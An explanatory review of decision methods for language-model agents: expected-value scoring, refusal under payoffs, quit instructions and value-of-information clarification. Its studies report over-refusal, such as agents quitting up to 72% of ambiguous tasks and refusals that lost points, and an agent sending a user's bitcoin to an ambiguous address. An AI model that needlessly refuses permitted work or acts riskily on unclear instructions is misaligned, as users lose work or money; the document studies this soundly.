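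Hard prohibitions apply regardless of the reward. An agent that may never send passwords to outsiders must refuse however much it would gain by sending one. It will obey the rule even in the rare case where breaking it would be right, such as when an outside engineer needs a password to stop an attack. Prohibitions also cover only what someone thought to forbid. Almost any message has some tiny chance of containing a secret, and an agent that refused every such risk could send almost nothing, so someone still has to decide how probable a violation must be before the rule applies. Prohibitions therefore work best where a program can check for a violation directly, for instance by blocking any message that contains a stored password.

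## Scoring the candidate actions and deciding whether to act at all

Hard prohibitions remove some actions, but the agent still has to choose among the rest. It can give each candidate action a score, then act only if the best score exceeds the value of doing nothing. Published scores often omit part of the expected-value formula. Language models often don't apply the formula when they also have to solve the task, even if the prompt states every payoff.

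### SayCan and its successors

SayCan, a Google system from *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), was an early method for scoring a robot's actions. The robot had a fixed set of skills it had learned in advance, and SayCan multiplied two numbers for each skill:

score = usefulness × feasibility

Usefulness is the probability that a language model assigns to the skill's description as the next step towards the user's request. A separate learned model estimates feasibility, which is the probability that the robot can carry out the skill from its current position. Suppose a user asks the robot to clean up a spilled drink. The language model assigns 0.6 to using a vacuum cleaner and 0.3 to fetching a sponge, but the robot's estimated chance of success is 5% with the vacuum cleaner and 80% with the sponge. Multiplying the two probabilities gives scores of 0.03 and 0.24, so the robot fetches the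 sponge.

The product has no term for damage. Usefulness is measured as the probability of text, not in money or time, so the score can rank skills but can't show whether any of them is worth doing. The robot also needs a trained feasibility estimate for every skill, which is impractical for an agent that can type any command.

No single method has replaced SayCan. In *Model-Based Imaginative Planning for Embodied Agents* (2026), a language model proposes actions, a world model simulates where each would lead, and the language model revises its choice. *Natural Language PDDL (NL-PDDL) for Open-world Goal-oriented Commonsense Regression Planning* (Liu, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses formal planning, which also determines what the agent must observe before it can act. The Planner-Composer-Evaluator (PCE), the system in *From Assumptions to Actions*, comes closest to an explicit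 expected-value calculation.

### A tree of assumptions

PCE is for agents that share household chores and can see only part of the house. A language model's reasoning about such chores contains many guesses, such as "the cabinet might contain a fork", but the model rarely weighs these guesses against each other. PCE makes them explicit in three steps, each of which uses a language model:

1. The Planner reads the goal, recent messages and available actions, and proposes an action along with its reasoning.
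2. The Composer extracts the uncertain assumptions from this reasoning and arranges them in a tree. Each assumption splits the tree into a true branch and a false branch, normally up to three levels deep. Each path through the tree is a scenario and ends in an action that suits it. The Composer can also add assumptions that the Planner missed.
3. The Evaluator rates the likelihood of each scenario, how much the action would help if the scenario holds (the gain), and the cost of trying it.

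The program then scores each path and takes the action at the end of the best one:

*U* = likelihood × gain − *λ* × cost

The cost depends on how far the agent has to walk or how long its message is, and *λ* sets how much the cost matters.

In one example, an agent in a bathroom is looking for a fork. The first assumption is that a nearby cabinet contains one, in which case the agent should open it. If the cabinet doesn't, the agent's partner Bob may have already taken the fork, so the agent should ask him. If he hasn't, the agent should try the kitchen.

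The Evaluator gives ratings from 1 to 5, which PCE converts to a scale from 0 to 1. In a sample set of ratings, grabbing a fork gets 4 for likelihood, 5 for gain and 3 for cost. If the conversion divides by five and *λ* is 1, the score is 0.8 × 1 − 0.6 = 0.2. Asking Bob (4, 2 and 1) scores 0.12 and checking a kitchen cabinet (3, 4 and 5) scores −0.52, so the agent grabs the fork.

*From Assumptions to Actions* tests pairs of agents on two simulated benchmarks. In C-WAH, they do chores such as setting a table, and taking fewer steps is better. In TDW-MAT, they must carry ten objects to a destination, and the score is the share they deliver. The table compares PCE with the best of four earlier systems for each model.

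| Model | C-WAH steps, PCE | C-WAH steps, best earlier system | TDW-MAT delivered, PCE | TDW-MAT delivered, best earlier system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 42.8 | 46.8 | 87.5% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 49.6 | 53.9 | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.2 | 62.6 | 70.8% | 67.5% |

PCE did best in all six comparisons and usually sent far fewer messages. But on C-WAH, which has just ten tasks, it needed only 5% to 9% fewer steps than the runner-up.

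The tree and the scores account for only part of PCE's performance. With GPT-4o mini, the Planner alone needed 46.7 steps on C-WAH, about the same as the best earlier system. Adding the tree and the scores reduced the steps by 8% but used 66% more tokens. Neither addition helped without the other, since PCE needed 46.8 steps without the tree and 47.3 without the scores. Removing the Planner increased the steps the most, to 56.5.

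The benefit also depends on the settings. The paper reports 12 variants that each change one setting, and five did worse than the Planner alone. Halving *λ* raised the total to 58.7 steps. Remembering either two or four recent messages instead of three raised it to nearly 50. It is hard to see why three messages would be so much better than both two and four, so some of PCE's advantage may come from chance or from tuning the settings to these ten tasks.

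The Evaluator's ratings are also rough. Four human experts rated the same paths on the five-point scale, and the Evaluator differed from them by an average of 0.91 for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. The paper calls this strong alignment, but an evaluator that always answered 3 would be off by an average of only 1.2 if the experts used all five ratings equally often. Errors of this size matter because raising both likelihood and gain from 3 to 4 raises their product from 0.36 to 0.64.

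The scoring seems to catch some mistakes. Experts judged 81% of the Composer's assumptions valid. Paths with an invalid assumption got an average final score of 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the others. In one case, the Planner proposed searching a bedroom that the agent had already searched. The Evaluator rated that scenario very unlikely, and the agent went to the unexplored kitchen instead.

In a user study, 12 people did chores with three versions of the agent. Tasks took 72 steps with PCE, 76 with a version that never sent messages, and 114 with a version that sent one before every physical action. Participants rated PCE highest for usefulness, efficiency, trust and doing what they intended. These results support sending messages selectively, but they don't test the formula, because no other version sent messages selectively.

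### Adding up the scenarios

PCE scores each path rather than each action, so it undervalues an action that suits several scenarios.

| Scenario | Likelihood | Action | Gain | Path score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | A | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.35 | A | 0.6 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.30 | B | 0.9 | 0.27 |

PCE would choose B because its path has the highest score. But if each action is useless outside its own scenarios, A has an expected gain of 0.42 and B only 0.27. The choice also depends on how finely the Composer divides the possibilities. If it had combined the first two scenarios into one with a likelihood of 0.70, A would have scored 0.42 and PCE would have chosen it.

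*From Assumptions to Actions* comes close to fixing this. The Composer is prompted to write separate paths even when two scenarios lead to the same action, so that expected values can be computed. But neither the formula nor the rest of the method adds these paths together. The likelihood ratings also don't work as probabilities. Only one path through a tree can be true, so they should add up to no more than 1, but the sample ratings (4, 3 and 4 out of 5) add up to 2.2.

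The formula also has no term for damage, since it assigns zero gain to an action whose scenario is false. Suppose B does damage worth 0.8 if scenario 1 is true. Its path still scores 0.27, but its expected value is 0.27 − 0.35 × 0.8 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than doing nothing. The Evaluator must judge how "costly, risky, or burdensome" an action is, but its prompt explains this in terms of distance, messages and wasted effort. The paper doesn't discuss damage from acting on a false assumption.

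A corrected score rates each action in every scenario, including those it doesn't suit:

EV(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × [*G*(*a*, *s*) − *H*(*a*, *s*)] − *c*(*a*)

Here *P*(*s*) is the probability of scenario *s*, and the probabilities sum to 1. *G* and *H* are the gain and harm from action *a* in that scenario, and *c* is the running cost, which is counted once. With only two scenarios, success and failure, the corrected score equals the earlier formula, *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*. The corrected score needs more ratings because three scenarios and two actions give six combinations to rate instead of three paths.

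### Answering or refusing at different stakes

Language models can also weigh cost, reward and the probability of success in their own reasoning. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested how well they do this in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*. They gave models four-option multiple-choice questions, stated the points for a right and a wrong answer, and let the models refuse for 0 points. The six models in the main experiments date from 2024, so the results may not describe current models.

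The table shows the action threshold for each pair of payoffs and how often two of the models refused on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Points if right / wrong | Action threshold | Value of a random guess | GPT-4o refused | Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | 0.89 | −5.75 | 6% | 22% |
| +1 / −4 | 0.80 | −2.75 | 4% | 16% |
| +4 / −1 | 0.20 | +0.25 | 4% | 6% |
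| +8 / −1 | 0.11 | +1.25 | 3% | 6% |

A random guess is right 25% of the time, so a model should never refuse at the two lower thresholds. At the two higher thresholds, it should answer only when it is confident. GPT-4o got about half of the GPQA questions wrong, so at a threshold of 0.89 it should have refused at least that many. Even when a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, GPT-4o refused to answer only 7% of the questions.

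The same models did much better on pure gambles. Wu and colleagues kept the payoffs the same and offered the models four boxes, one of which held a prize. The models refused at least 97% of the time at the two higher thresholds and at most 8% of the time at the two lower ones.

So the models could weigh payoffs correctly but usually didn't when they also had to answer a question. The latest version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* reports that, among 100 responses checked from each experiment, the models calculated an expected value in 95 responses to gambles but only 4 responses to questions. All 4 calculations were correct. In one response without a calculation, the model was 95% confident but argued that an 8-point penalty outweighed a 1-point reward. But the expected value of answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55 points.

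Wu and colleagues argue that models have the three skills a question requires (finding the answer, estimating the chance that it is right, and weighing the payoffs) but don't reliably combine them. In a gamble, the odds are given, so the model only has to weigh the payoffs. Overconfidence probably contributes too, because a model that overestimates its chance of being right will answer too often even if it weighs the payoffs correctly.

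Wu and colleagues therefore tried a separate call for each skill. The first call answers the question without access to the payoffs. The second receives the answer and gives a confidence in it. The third receives the answer, the confidence and the payoffs, and decides whether to submit the answer. The table shows the average scores of all six models on GPQA and on MMLU, an easier set of questions on many subjects. A model would score 1 if every answer was right and 0 if it refused every question.

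| Points if right / wrong | GPQA, payoffs not stated | GPQA, payoffs stated | GPQA, separate calls | MMLU, payoffs not stated | MMLU, payoffs stated | MMLU, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −8 | −3.66 | −3.47 | −1.31 | −0.41 | −0.36 | 0.01 |
| +1 / −4 | −1.59 | −1.52 | −0.94 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| +4 / −1 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| +8 / −1 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |

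Using a separate call for each of the three steps helped a lot at high stakes, while stating the payoffs alone helped a little. Listing the same steps in a single prompt gave no consistent improvement, perhaps because models don't reliably follow several instructions at once. With separate calls, the models calculated expected values much more often. But on GPQA, models using separate calls still scored well below zero at high stakes, so refusing every question would have been better.

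The second call gave more accurate confidence when it received only the letter of the chosen answer, without the reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning also improved the final score in 10 of 12 comparisons on MMLU. The loss of accuracy when the reasoning was included resembles the coding agents' overconfidence after seeing a tidy patch.

Separate calls also helped two early reasoning models. At +1/−8 on GPQA, they raised o3-mini's score from −1.74 to −0.52 and DeepSeek-R1's from −1.41 to −0.23. It is unclear whether the newest models still need separate calls, although Wang and colleagues saw similar over-answering in models from 2025.

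Using separate calls lowered scores at low stakes because the models still refused some questions. When a correct answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, each refusal gives up at least the 1.25 points expected from a random guess. GPT-4o mini lost the most. Its GPQA score at these payoffs fell from 0.32 to 0.14. Across all the low-stakes runs, scores tended to fall more when models refused more often. Wu and colleagues recommend removing the option to refuse whenever guessing has a positive expected value.

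That advice suits multiple-choice questions, where even a guess has a known chance of being right, but an agent's guess at a command has no known chance of success. A more general solution is to replace the third call with a program that compares the confidence with the threshold. At +8/−1, the program would submit any answer with a confidence above 0.11, so it would probably reject very few. At high stakes, the confidence would need recalibrating first.

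### Letting the agent quit

A developer who has no estimates of probabilities or payoffs can tell the agent when to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 12 models with ToolEmu's simulated tools. The 144 tasks are harmless requests that leave out something important. For example, a user asks the agent to send all their bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses.

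Bonagiri and colleagues compared three prompts. The first was an ordinary prompt that didn't mention quitting. In the second, they told the agent only that it could quit. In the third, they told it that it must quit if it couldn't rule out harm from any of its possible next actions, or if it needed more information to act safely, but not if it had a definitely safe action available or could safely find out more first. In the bitcoin task, the agent sent the money to the first address under the first two prompts, but under the third it stopped and asked the user which address to use.

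A separate language model graded safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The table compares the ordinary prompt with the third prompt for five of the models.

| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.02 → 2.23 | 1.06 → 1.05 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.91 → 1.87 | 1.18 → 0.87 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.86 → 1.15 | 1.07 → 1.13 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.80 → 2.13 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 12% |
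| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.79 → 0.83 | 1% |

Across all 12 models, the third prompt raised safety by an average of 0.39 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. Merely allowing the agent to quit raised safety by 0.17. With the third prompt, the six closed models gained 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open-weight models mostly did not follow the instruction and gained 0.15 in safety.

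An agent's helpfulness score can stay nearly the same even when it finishes far fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of its tasks, so it finished at most 28%. Its score barely changed because quitting a risky, ambiguous task earns 2 points out of 3, while a dangerous action earns 0. This grading is reasonable, since most users would rather be asked than lose money, but a user who needs the work done would see a much larger loss in helpfulness. All the tasks also contain some risk, so the results don't show how often an agent would needlessly quit ordinary work.

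The instruction also applies regardless of the stakes. An agent that must quit whenever it can't rule out harm has an action threshold close to 1, whether it might lose a database or a temporary file. The instruction is therefore a useful safeguard for actions whose potential harm nobody has estimated. Where estimates exist, scoring actions can let the agent take more of the harmless ones.

### A scoring procedure

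A developer could combine the useful parts of these methods as follows, although nobody seems to have tested the combination:

1. List the candidate actions, including doing nothing, and remove any that a hard rule forbids.
2. List the assumptions that could change the choice, and turn them into scenarios of which exactly one must be true. Include one for "something else".
3. Ask a model for the likelihood of each scenario in a separate call, without showing it the action the agent prefers. Scale the answers so that they add up to 1, and recalibrate them if there are past outcomes to compare them with.
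4. Estimate the gain and harm from every action in every scenario, in a common unit.
5. Have a program calculate the expected values and choose the highest.
6. Work out how far the probabilities would have to move to change the choice.

For the second step, a prompt from *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) may help. Before the model tries to answer a question, the prompt has it list the information it would need.

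Suppose an online shop's website has stopped working. An engineer will arrive in an hour, and the shop will lose $200 in sales before then. The agent can restore yesterday's copy of the database, restart the web server, or leave the site alone and report the fault. A model gives likelihoods of 0.8 for a damaged database, 0.5 for a stuck process, 0.5 for a memory leak (a fault that gradually uses up the server's memory) and 0.2 for something else. These add up to 2, so the program halves them.

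If the database is damaged, restoring the copy fixes it and loses no more data, because today's orders are already unreadable. Otherwise, restoring the copy erases today's orders, which would cost $300 to reconstruct. Restarting the server fixes a stuck process. If the problem is a memory leak, restarting relieves it only temporarily and saves $120 of the sales.

| Scenario | Probability | Restore | Restart | Leave alone |
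|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged database | 0.40 | +$200 | $0 | $0 |
| Stuck process | 0.25 | −$300 | +$200 | $0 |
| Memory leak | 0.25 | −$300 | +$120 | $0 |
| Something else | 0.10 | −$300 | $0 | $0 |
| Running cost | | $5 | $10 | $0 |
| **Expected value** | | **−$105** | **+$70** | **$0** |

The agent should restart the server. If it scored paths by PCE's method, it would restore the database, which is the worst option, because that path scores 0.40 × 200 − 5 = $75, while the two restart paths score $40 and $20.

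Restarting is also a robust choice. It is better than doing nothing as long as the two faults it can help with have a combined probability above about 0.06, and the estimate is 0.50. Restoring the database is better than doing nothing only if the probability of a damaged database is above 0.61, and better than restarting only if that probability is above about 0.68.

Suppose the agent restarts the server and the site stays down. This rules out the stuck process and the memory leak, so the probability of a damaged database rises to 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. If the other figures haven't changed, restoring the copy is now worth 0.80 × 200 − 0.20 × 300 − 5 = $95. But 0.80 is only 19 points above the threshold of 0.61, and models often overestimate their chance of success by 20 points or more. If the model overestimates the probability of its diagnosis by 20 points, the true probability is 0.60 and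 restoring the copy would lose $5 on average, so the agent would do better to leave the database alone.

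## Deciding whether to check or ask before acting

Before restoring the online shop's database, the agent could test whether it is damaged. Suppose the test is conclusive and takes five minutes, during which the shop loses about $17 in sales. With a 0.80 probability of damage, restoring the copy straight away is worth $95. If the agent tests first, it restores the copy only when the database is damaged, which is worth 0.80 × $195 = $156, or $139 after subtracting the lost sales. Testing also helps if the agent has overestimated the probability of damage. If the true probability is 0.60, testing first still gains $100 on average, while restoring straight away loses $5.

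### The value of an answer

The value of information is the expected value of the best action after learning something, minus the expected value of the best action now:

VoI = Σ *P*(*y*) × max over *a* of EV(*a* | *y*) − max over *a* of EV(*a*)

Here *y* ranges over the possible answers, and EV(*a* | *y*) is the expected value of action *a* once the agent knows the answer. The agent should find out only if the value of knowing the answer exceeds the cost of getting it. In the shop, the test is worth $156 − $95 = $61 and costs $17.

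The same calculation works for asking the user a question. Suppose a user tells an agent to send a contract to Sam, and the address book lists two Sams. The agent estimates a 0.95 probability that the user means Sam Lee. Sending the contract to the right Sam saves the user $10 of work, and sending it to the wrong one costs $100. Sending it to Sam Lee now has an expected value of 9.50 − 5 = $4.50. Asking first raises that to $10, before counting the interruption, so the answer is worth $5.50. If the interruption costs the user $2, the agent should ask.

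At a probability of 0.99, the answer would be worth only $1.10, and the agent should send the contract without asking. The break-even point is about 0.98. If the attachment were a lunch menu and a mistake cost $1, the break-even point would fall to about 0.82.

An agent can sometimes run a quick check instead of asking the user. Suppose it searches Sam Lee's old emails for a mention of the contract. The search finds one 90% of the time if he is the right person and 20% of the time if he isn't. If the agent finds a mention, it is 98.8% sure he is the right person and sends the contract. Otherwise, it asks. This plan is worth $8.63 before the cost of the search, compared with $8 for asking immediately, and it interrupts the user in only 13.5% of these cases.

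An answer has no value if the agent would do the same thing whatever the answer was. In theory, free information can't lower the best expected value, because the agent can always ignore it and take the action it would have taken anyway. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the standard proof.

The proof assumes that the agent updates its probabilities correctly, which language models often don't do. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a search tool raised models' accuracy on answerable questions by an average of 24.0%, but lowered their accuracy at declining unanswerable ones by 12.8%. For most models, the failure that used the most resources was searching repeatedly for an answer that didn't exist. More reasoning effort also seemed to increase unnecessary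 searches. So an agent needs to account for the resources each check uses and recognise when another check won't help.

### The box problem

Calibrate-Then-Act, the method of Ding and colleagues, estimates probabilities for what an agent can't observe, puts them in the prompt, and leaves the decision to the model. Their simplest test is a version of Pandora's Box, a search problem from economics. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a discount factor γ, or commit to a box and end the game. If γ is 0.8, each check reduces the remaining reward by a fifth.

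The best policy considers only the most likely box. If that box has probability *q*, the value of the game is

*V* = max{ *q*, γ × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × *V*′] }

where *V*′ is the value of the game that remains if the box turns out to be empty. When one box is left, the agent knows where the prize is, so the value is 1.

Suppose the boxes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent checks the first and finds it empty, the probabilities of the other two rise to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent can then commit to the likelier box, for an expected reward of 0.6, or check one of the two and be certain which is right, for an expected reward of γ.

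| Discount γ | Value if the first box is empty | Check the first box | Commit to the first box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Checking is best at a discount of 0.8, and committing is best at 0.6 and 0.4.

The main text of the paper gives a shorter rule: commit if the best box's probability is greater than γ, and otherwise check. At a discount of 0.6, an agent following this rule would check, because the best box's probability is only 0.5, but committing is worth more. The rule is wrong here because it treats a check as worth γ, which is true only if the agent always knows where the prize is afterwards. With two boxes it does, but with three, finding one empty leaves it unsure about the other two. For these probabilities, the short rule is wrong at any discount between 0.5 and about 0.62. The algorithm and proof in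 the paper's appendix use the full formula, and Ding and colleagues scored the models against that algorithm, so the error doesn't affect their results.

They ran 100 three-box games with Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason before it answers or reply directly.

| Setting | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reply, no probabilities | 11% | 0.441 |
| Reasoning, no probabilities | 23% | 0.476 |
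| Direct reply, probabilities supplied | 20% | 0.436 |
| Reasoning, probabilities supplied | 94% | 0.625 |
| Best possible policy | 100% | 0.649 |

A model that doesn't know the probabilities can match the best policy only by luck, so the rise from 23% to 94% is not very surprising. The 20% is more informative because that model had the probabilities and still played badly. In one game, the boxes had probabilities of 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and the discount was 0.2. Without reasoning, the model checked the first two boxes, found both empty and took the third, for a reward of at most 0.04. With reasoning, it calculated that committing to the second box was worth 0.68 and checking it only 0.192, so it committed to that box.

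### Looking up facts and testing code

In more realistic tasks, somebody has to estimate the probabilities, and the gains are much smaller. Ding and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 questions from PopQA and let it either answer from memory or first retrieve a document, which multiplied the reward by a discount between 0.1 and 0.65. The retrieval rule is

retrieve if γ × *p*(right after retrieval) ≥ *p*(right from memory)

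For example, if the model is right 58% of the time after retrieval and the discount is 0.5, retrieving is worth 0.58 × 0.5 = 0.29. The model should answer from memory only if its chance of being right is above 0.29. The estimated chance of being right from memory came from the model's stated confidence, after isotonic recalibration. The estimated chance of being right after retrieval was a single average for all questions.

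Always retrieving earned an average reward of 0.213, and never retrieving earned 0.226. The reasoning model earned 0.283 without the estimate for memory and 0.293 with it. With 1,000 questions, that 0.01 difference could easily be due to chance, and most of the improvement over always or never retrieving came from reasoning alone. Supplying the estimate did make the model more sensitive to the penalty for retrieving, so it retrieved less often as the penalty rose.

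The file-reading task is closer to an agent's ordinary work. The agent must write code that loads a data file and answers a question about it, but it doesn't know which character separates the columns, which quotation mark the file uses or whether to skip a header row. It can run a unit test that reveals one of these facts, or run its code with its best guess. Each test or code run multiplies the reward by a discount factor. A small separate model, trained on past files, uses hints in the filename to estimate how likely each possible answer is. Its top guess is right about 67% of the time for each fact, which is about as good as possible because the formats are partly random.

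Suppose each test multiplies the reward by 0.9, and so does each run of the code. If each of the agent's three guesses has a 0.67 chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is about 0.67³, or 0.30. Testing all three guesses and then running the code gives an expected reward of 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Running the code first, and testing and rerunning only if it fails, gives 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.9⁵ = 0.68, which is slightly better. If a run instead reduces the reward as much as four tests do, testing first gives 0.48 and running first gives only 0.42. A good agent should therefore decide whether to test first based on how much each action reduces the reward.

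| Method | Tests per task | Correct answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training, no estimates | 2.67 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| No training, estimates supplied | 2.51 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning, no estimates | 2.13 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning, estimates supplied | 1.98 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

After reinforcement learning, supplying the estimates raised the reward by only 0.009 on average. The gain was statistically significant when a run of the code cost half as much as a test or the same amount, but it disappeared when a run cost two or four times as much. A fixed rule of running the code first, using the same estimates, did about as well as the trained agent at three of the four cost ratios and clearly worse when a run cost four times as much as a test.

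An agent can do worse with bad estimates than with none. When Ding and colleagues corrupted the estimates so that the top guess was right 52% of the time instead of 67%, the trained agent's reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 of the agent trained without estimates. Confidently wrong estimates lowered it to 0.203, below the untrained model's reward.

### Why training settled on one habit

The agent trained without estimates never ran its code before testing, whatever the penalties were. It learned to run fewer tests, but not when to skip them altogether. Ding and colleagues conclude that it did not learn the link between filenames and formats from its training data.

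Their training method probably made this worse. It has the model attempt each task eight times and reinforces the attempts that earn more than the others. The untrained model never ran code first either, so there may have been hardly any such attempts to reinforce. Testing first also gives a correct answer nearly every time, while a sensible guess at the format fails about 70% of the time, so training would often penalize guesses that were good decisions.

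Predicting formats is easier for the small predictor because its training data include the true format of every file. The agent gets only a reward at the end of each task, so it would have to infer from many rewards how often each filename hint goes with each format. Ding and colleagues expect a similar problem with questions, arguing that a model trained for a long time on a set of questions is more likely to memorise facts than to learn how far to rely on its memory.

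### Fixed thresholds for asking a person

A common rule is for the agent to ask the user whenever its confidence is below a fixed threshold, such as 0.9. In the example with the two Sams, the right threshold was 0.98 for the contract and 0.82 for the lunch menu, so 0.9 is too low for the contract and too high for the menu. The rule also leaves out whether the user could answer the question and whether the answer would change what the agent does.

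KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that use a language model to plan, sets its threshold from data with a statistical method called conformal prediction. The model rates several possible next steps, and the robot discards those rated below the threshold. If exactly one step is left, the robot takes it, and otherwise it asks a person. Suppose a developer has 99 past instructions with the right step marked, and is willing to have the robot discard the right step 10% of the time. The threshold is then the 10th-lowest rating that the model gave to a right step. For new instructions of the same kind, the robot will keep the right step at least 90% of the time on average.

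If the cut-off is 0.25, ratings of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 leave one step above it, so the robot acts. Ratings of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 leave two, so it asks. The ratings don't need to be calibrated, which helps because models tend to be overconfident. But the guarantee fails if the new instructions differ from the old ones, and a 10% error rate that may be acceptable for lunch menus may be far too high for contracts. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that methods that ask whenever the model is uncertain, including KnowNo, don't directly consider what is at stake.

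### Calculating the value of a question

Dong and colleagues instead have a language model estimate the terms of the value-of-information formula at each turn:

1. The model assigns a probability to each thing the user might want.
2. It proposes a few questions with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no.
3. It predicts how the user would answer each question in each case.
4. It estimates the probabilities again after each possible answer, which gives the value of the best action at that point.
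5. The agent asks the question with the highest value after subtracting the price, or acts if no question is worth its price.

The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains: guessing an animal, diagnosing a patient, choosing a flight and shopping from a vague request. A correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10, but the penalty for asking a question was the same in both.

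In one pair of games, the method stopped asking about the animal after 8 questions and correctly guessed an alpaca, though the model was only 55% confident. An agent with a 90% confidence threshold went on to question 17 for the same animal. In the medical case, the threshold agent stopped after question 9 with a wrong diagnosis, while the method continued to question 13 and got it right. These examples are hand-picked, but they show how the stakes should affect the number of questions.

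The table gives Gemini's scores at different prices, with each alternative tuned by trying nine settings. The scores are consistent with a batch of ten animal games and one diagnosis, so the maximum is 20.

| Price per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never ask) |

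The paper's headline gain of 1.36 points comes from the middle row. A fuller table in its appendix lists scores of 4.05 and 3.79 for the same model and penalty for asking, so the true advantage may be much smaller. At the two highest penalties, the method scored lower than the best alternative, and at a penalty of 0.20 it did worse than an agent that never asked. A correct calculation would not do worse than never asking on average, so the model must have overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diagnoses than for animals.

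They describe the method as parameter-free because nobody has to tune a threshold, but somebody still has to set the penalty for asking a question and the value of success. These are better to set than a confidence threshold because an operator can relate them to a user's time, but a wrong penalty will make the agent ask too many or too few questions.

### Letting the user correct a mistake

An agent can also act first and let the user correct it. The method of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, called REVOIR, includes this possibility in the value of acting:

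value of acting = value of the first attempt + *P*(correction) × (value after the correction − cost of correcting)

Suppose a user asks for a summary, and the agent has a 0.7 chance of guessing the right format. The right summary saves the user 10 minutes, and answering a question or correcting a mistake takes one minute. Asking first saves 10 − 1 = 9 minutes. Acting first saves 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 9.7 minutes on average, because the user has to correct the agent only 30% of the time. Acting first is therefore better unless a correction takes more than about 3.3 times as long as an answer.

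This works for a summary, because a wrong one does no lasting harm, but not for the contract, because the wrong Sam would still know what was in it after a correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' framework allows for a cost of wrong actions, but in their question-answering experiments the cost depended only on message length.

Those experiments used ambiguous questions and a language model that played the user. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 1. When the first answer was final, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.495 without asking anything. With REVOIR, it scored 0.537 after an average of 1.9 questions and 0.553 after 5.6. An ordinary agent with the same model scored 0.541 after 3.8 questions. A model that had seen the right answer scored only 0.619, so there wasn't much room for improvement. REVOIR's main benefit was getting a score similar to the ordinary agent's with about half as many questions.

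When the user could correct the answer, REVOIR was the only method that reduced the total number of questions and corrections. It scored 0.57 with a total of 3.6 questions and corrections. A version that chose questions by how much they reduced uncertainty scored 0.58 but needed 6.9. An agent that kept asking until its uncertainty fell below a fixed level needed 12 and scored lower than REVOIR.

An agent that asks whichever question most reduces its uncertainty may ask about something that matters little. Suppose an agent booking a flight thinks the user is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, and is 90% sure which of two cities they mean. Asking about the city is better, because booking the wrong city is a far worse mistake than booking the wrong seat, even though asking about the seat would remove more uncertainty (1 bit of entropy, compared with 0.47).

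REVOIR also did well on ADAPT, a simulation of cooking for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions on this task, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. Part of this gain came from examples of other users' preferences in the prompt. Without them, REVOIR satisfied 50% to 52%, about the same as an agent that always asked, but it asked only an eleventh as many questions as that agent.

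Reasoning alone did not replace the calculation. GPT-5.4-mini asked for very few clarifications at higher reasoning effort, and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model used the extra reasoning to work on its answer rather than to check whether it had understood the question. This finding and the results on search suggest that more reasoning may make models search too often and ask too rarely.

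REVOIR looks only one question ahead. If an agent needs both a date and a recipient before it can send an invitation, either answer alone is useless, so REVOIR might ask for neither. It also estimates the chance of a correction as one minus the probability of its most probable interpretation. An overconfident agent will therefore expect few corrections, and a user who doesn't notice a mistake won't correct it. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether to accept an answer, so it was a fair but imperfect substitute for a person.

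### When a question still helps

The value of an answer also depends on how much work the agent has already done. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose that it can't exceed

value at the start × (1 − share of the actions so far that depend on the missing fact)

This assumes the agent can't undo those actions. A mistaken goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so an answer about the goal should lose its value quickly. A missing data source affects fewer steps, and the agent may find it without help.

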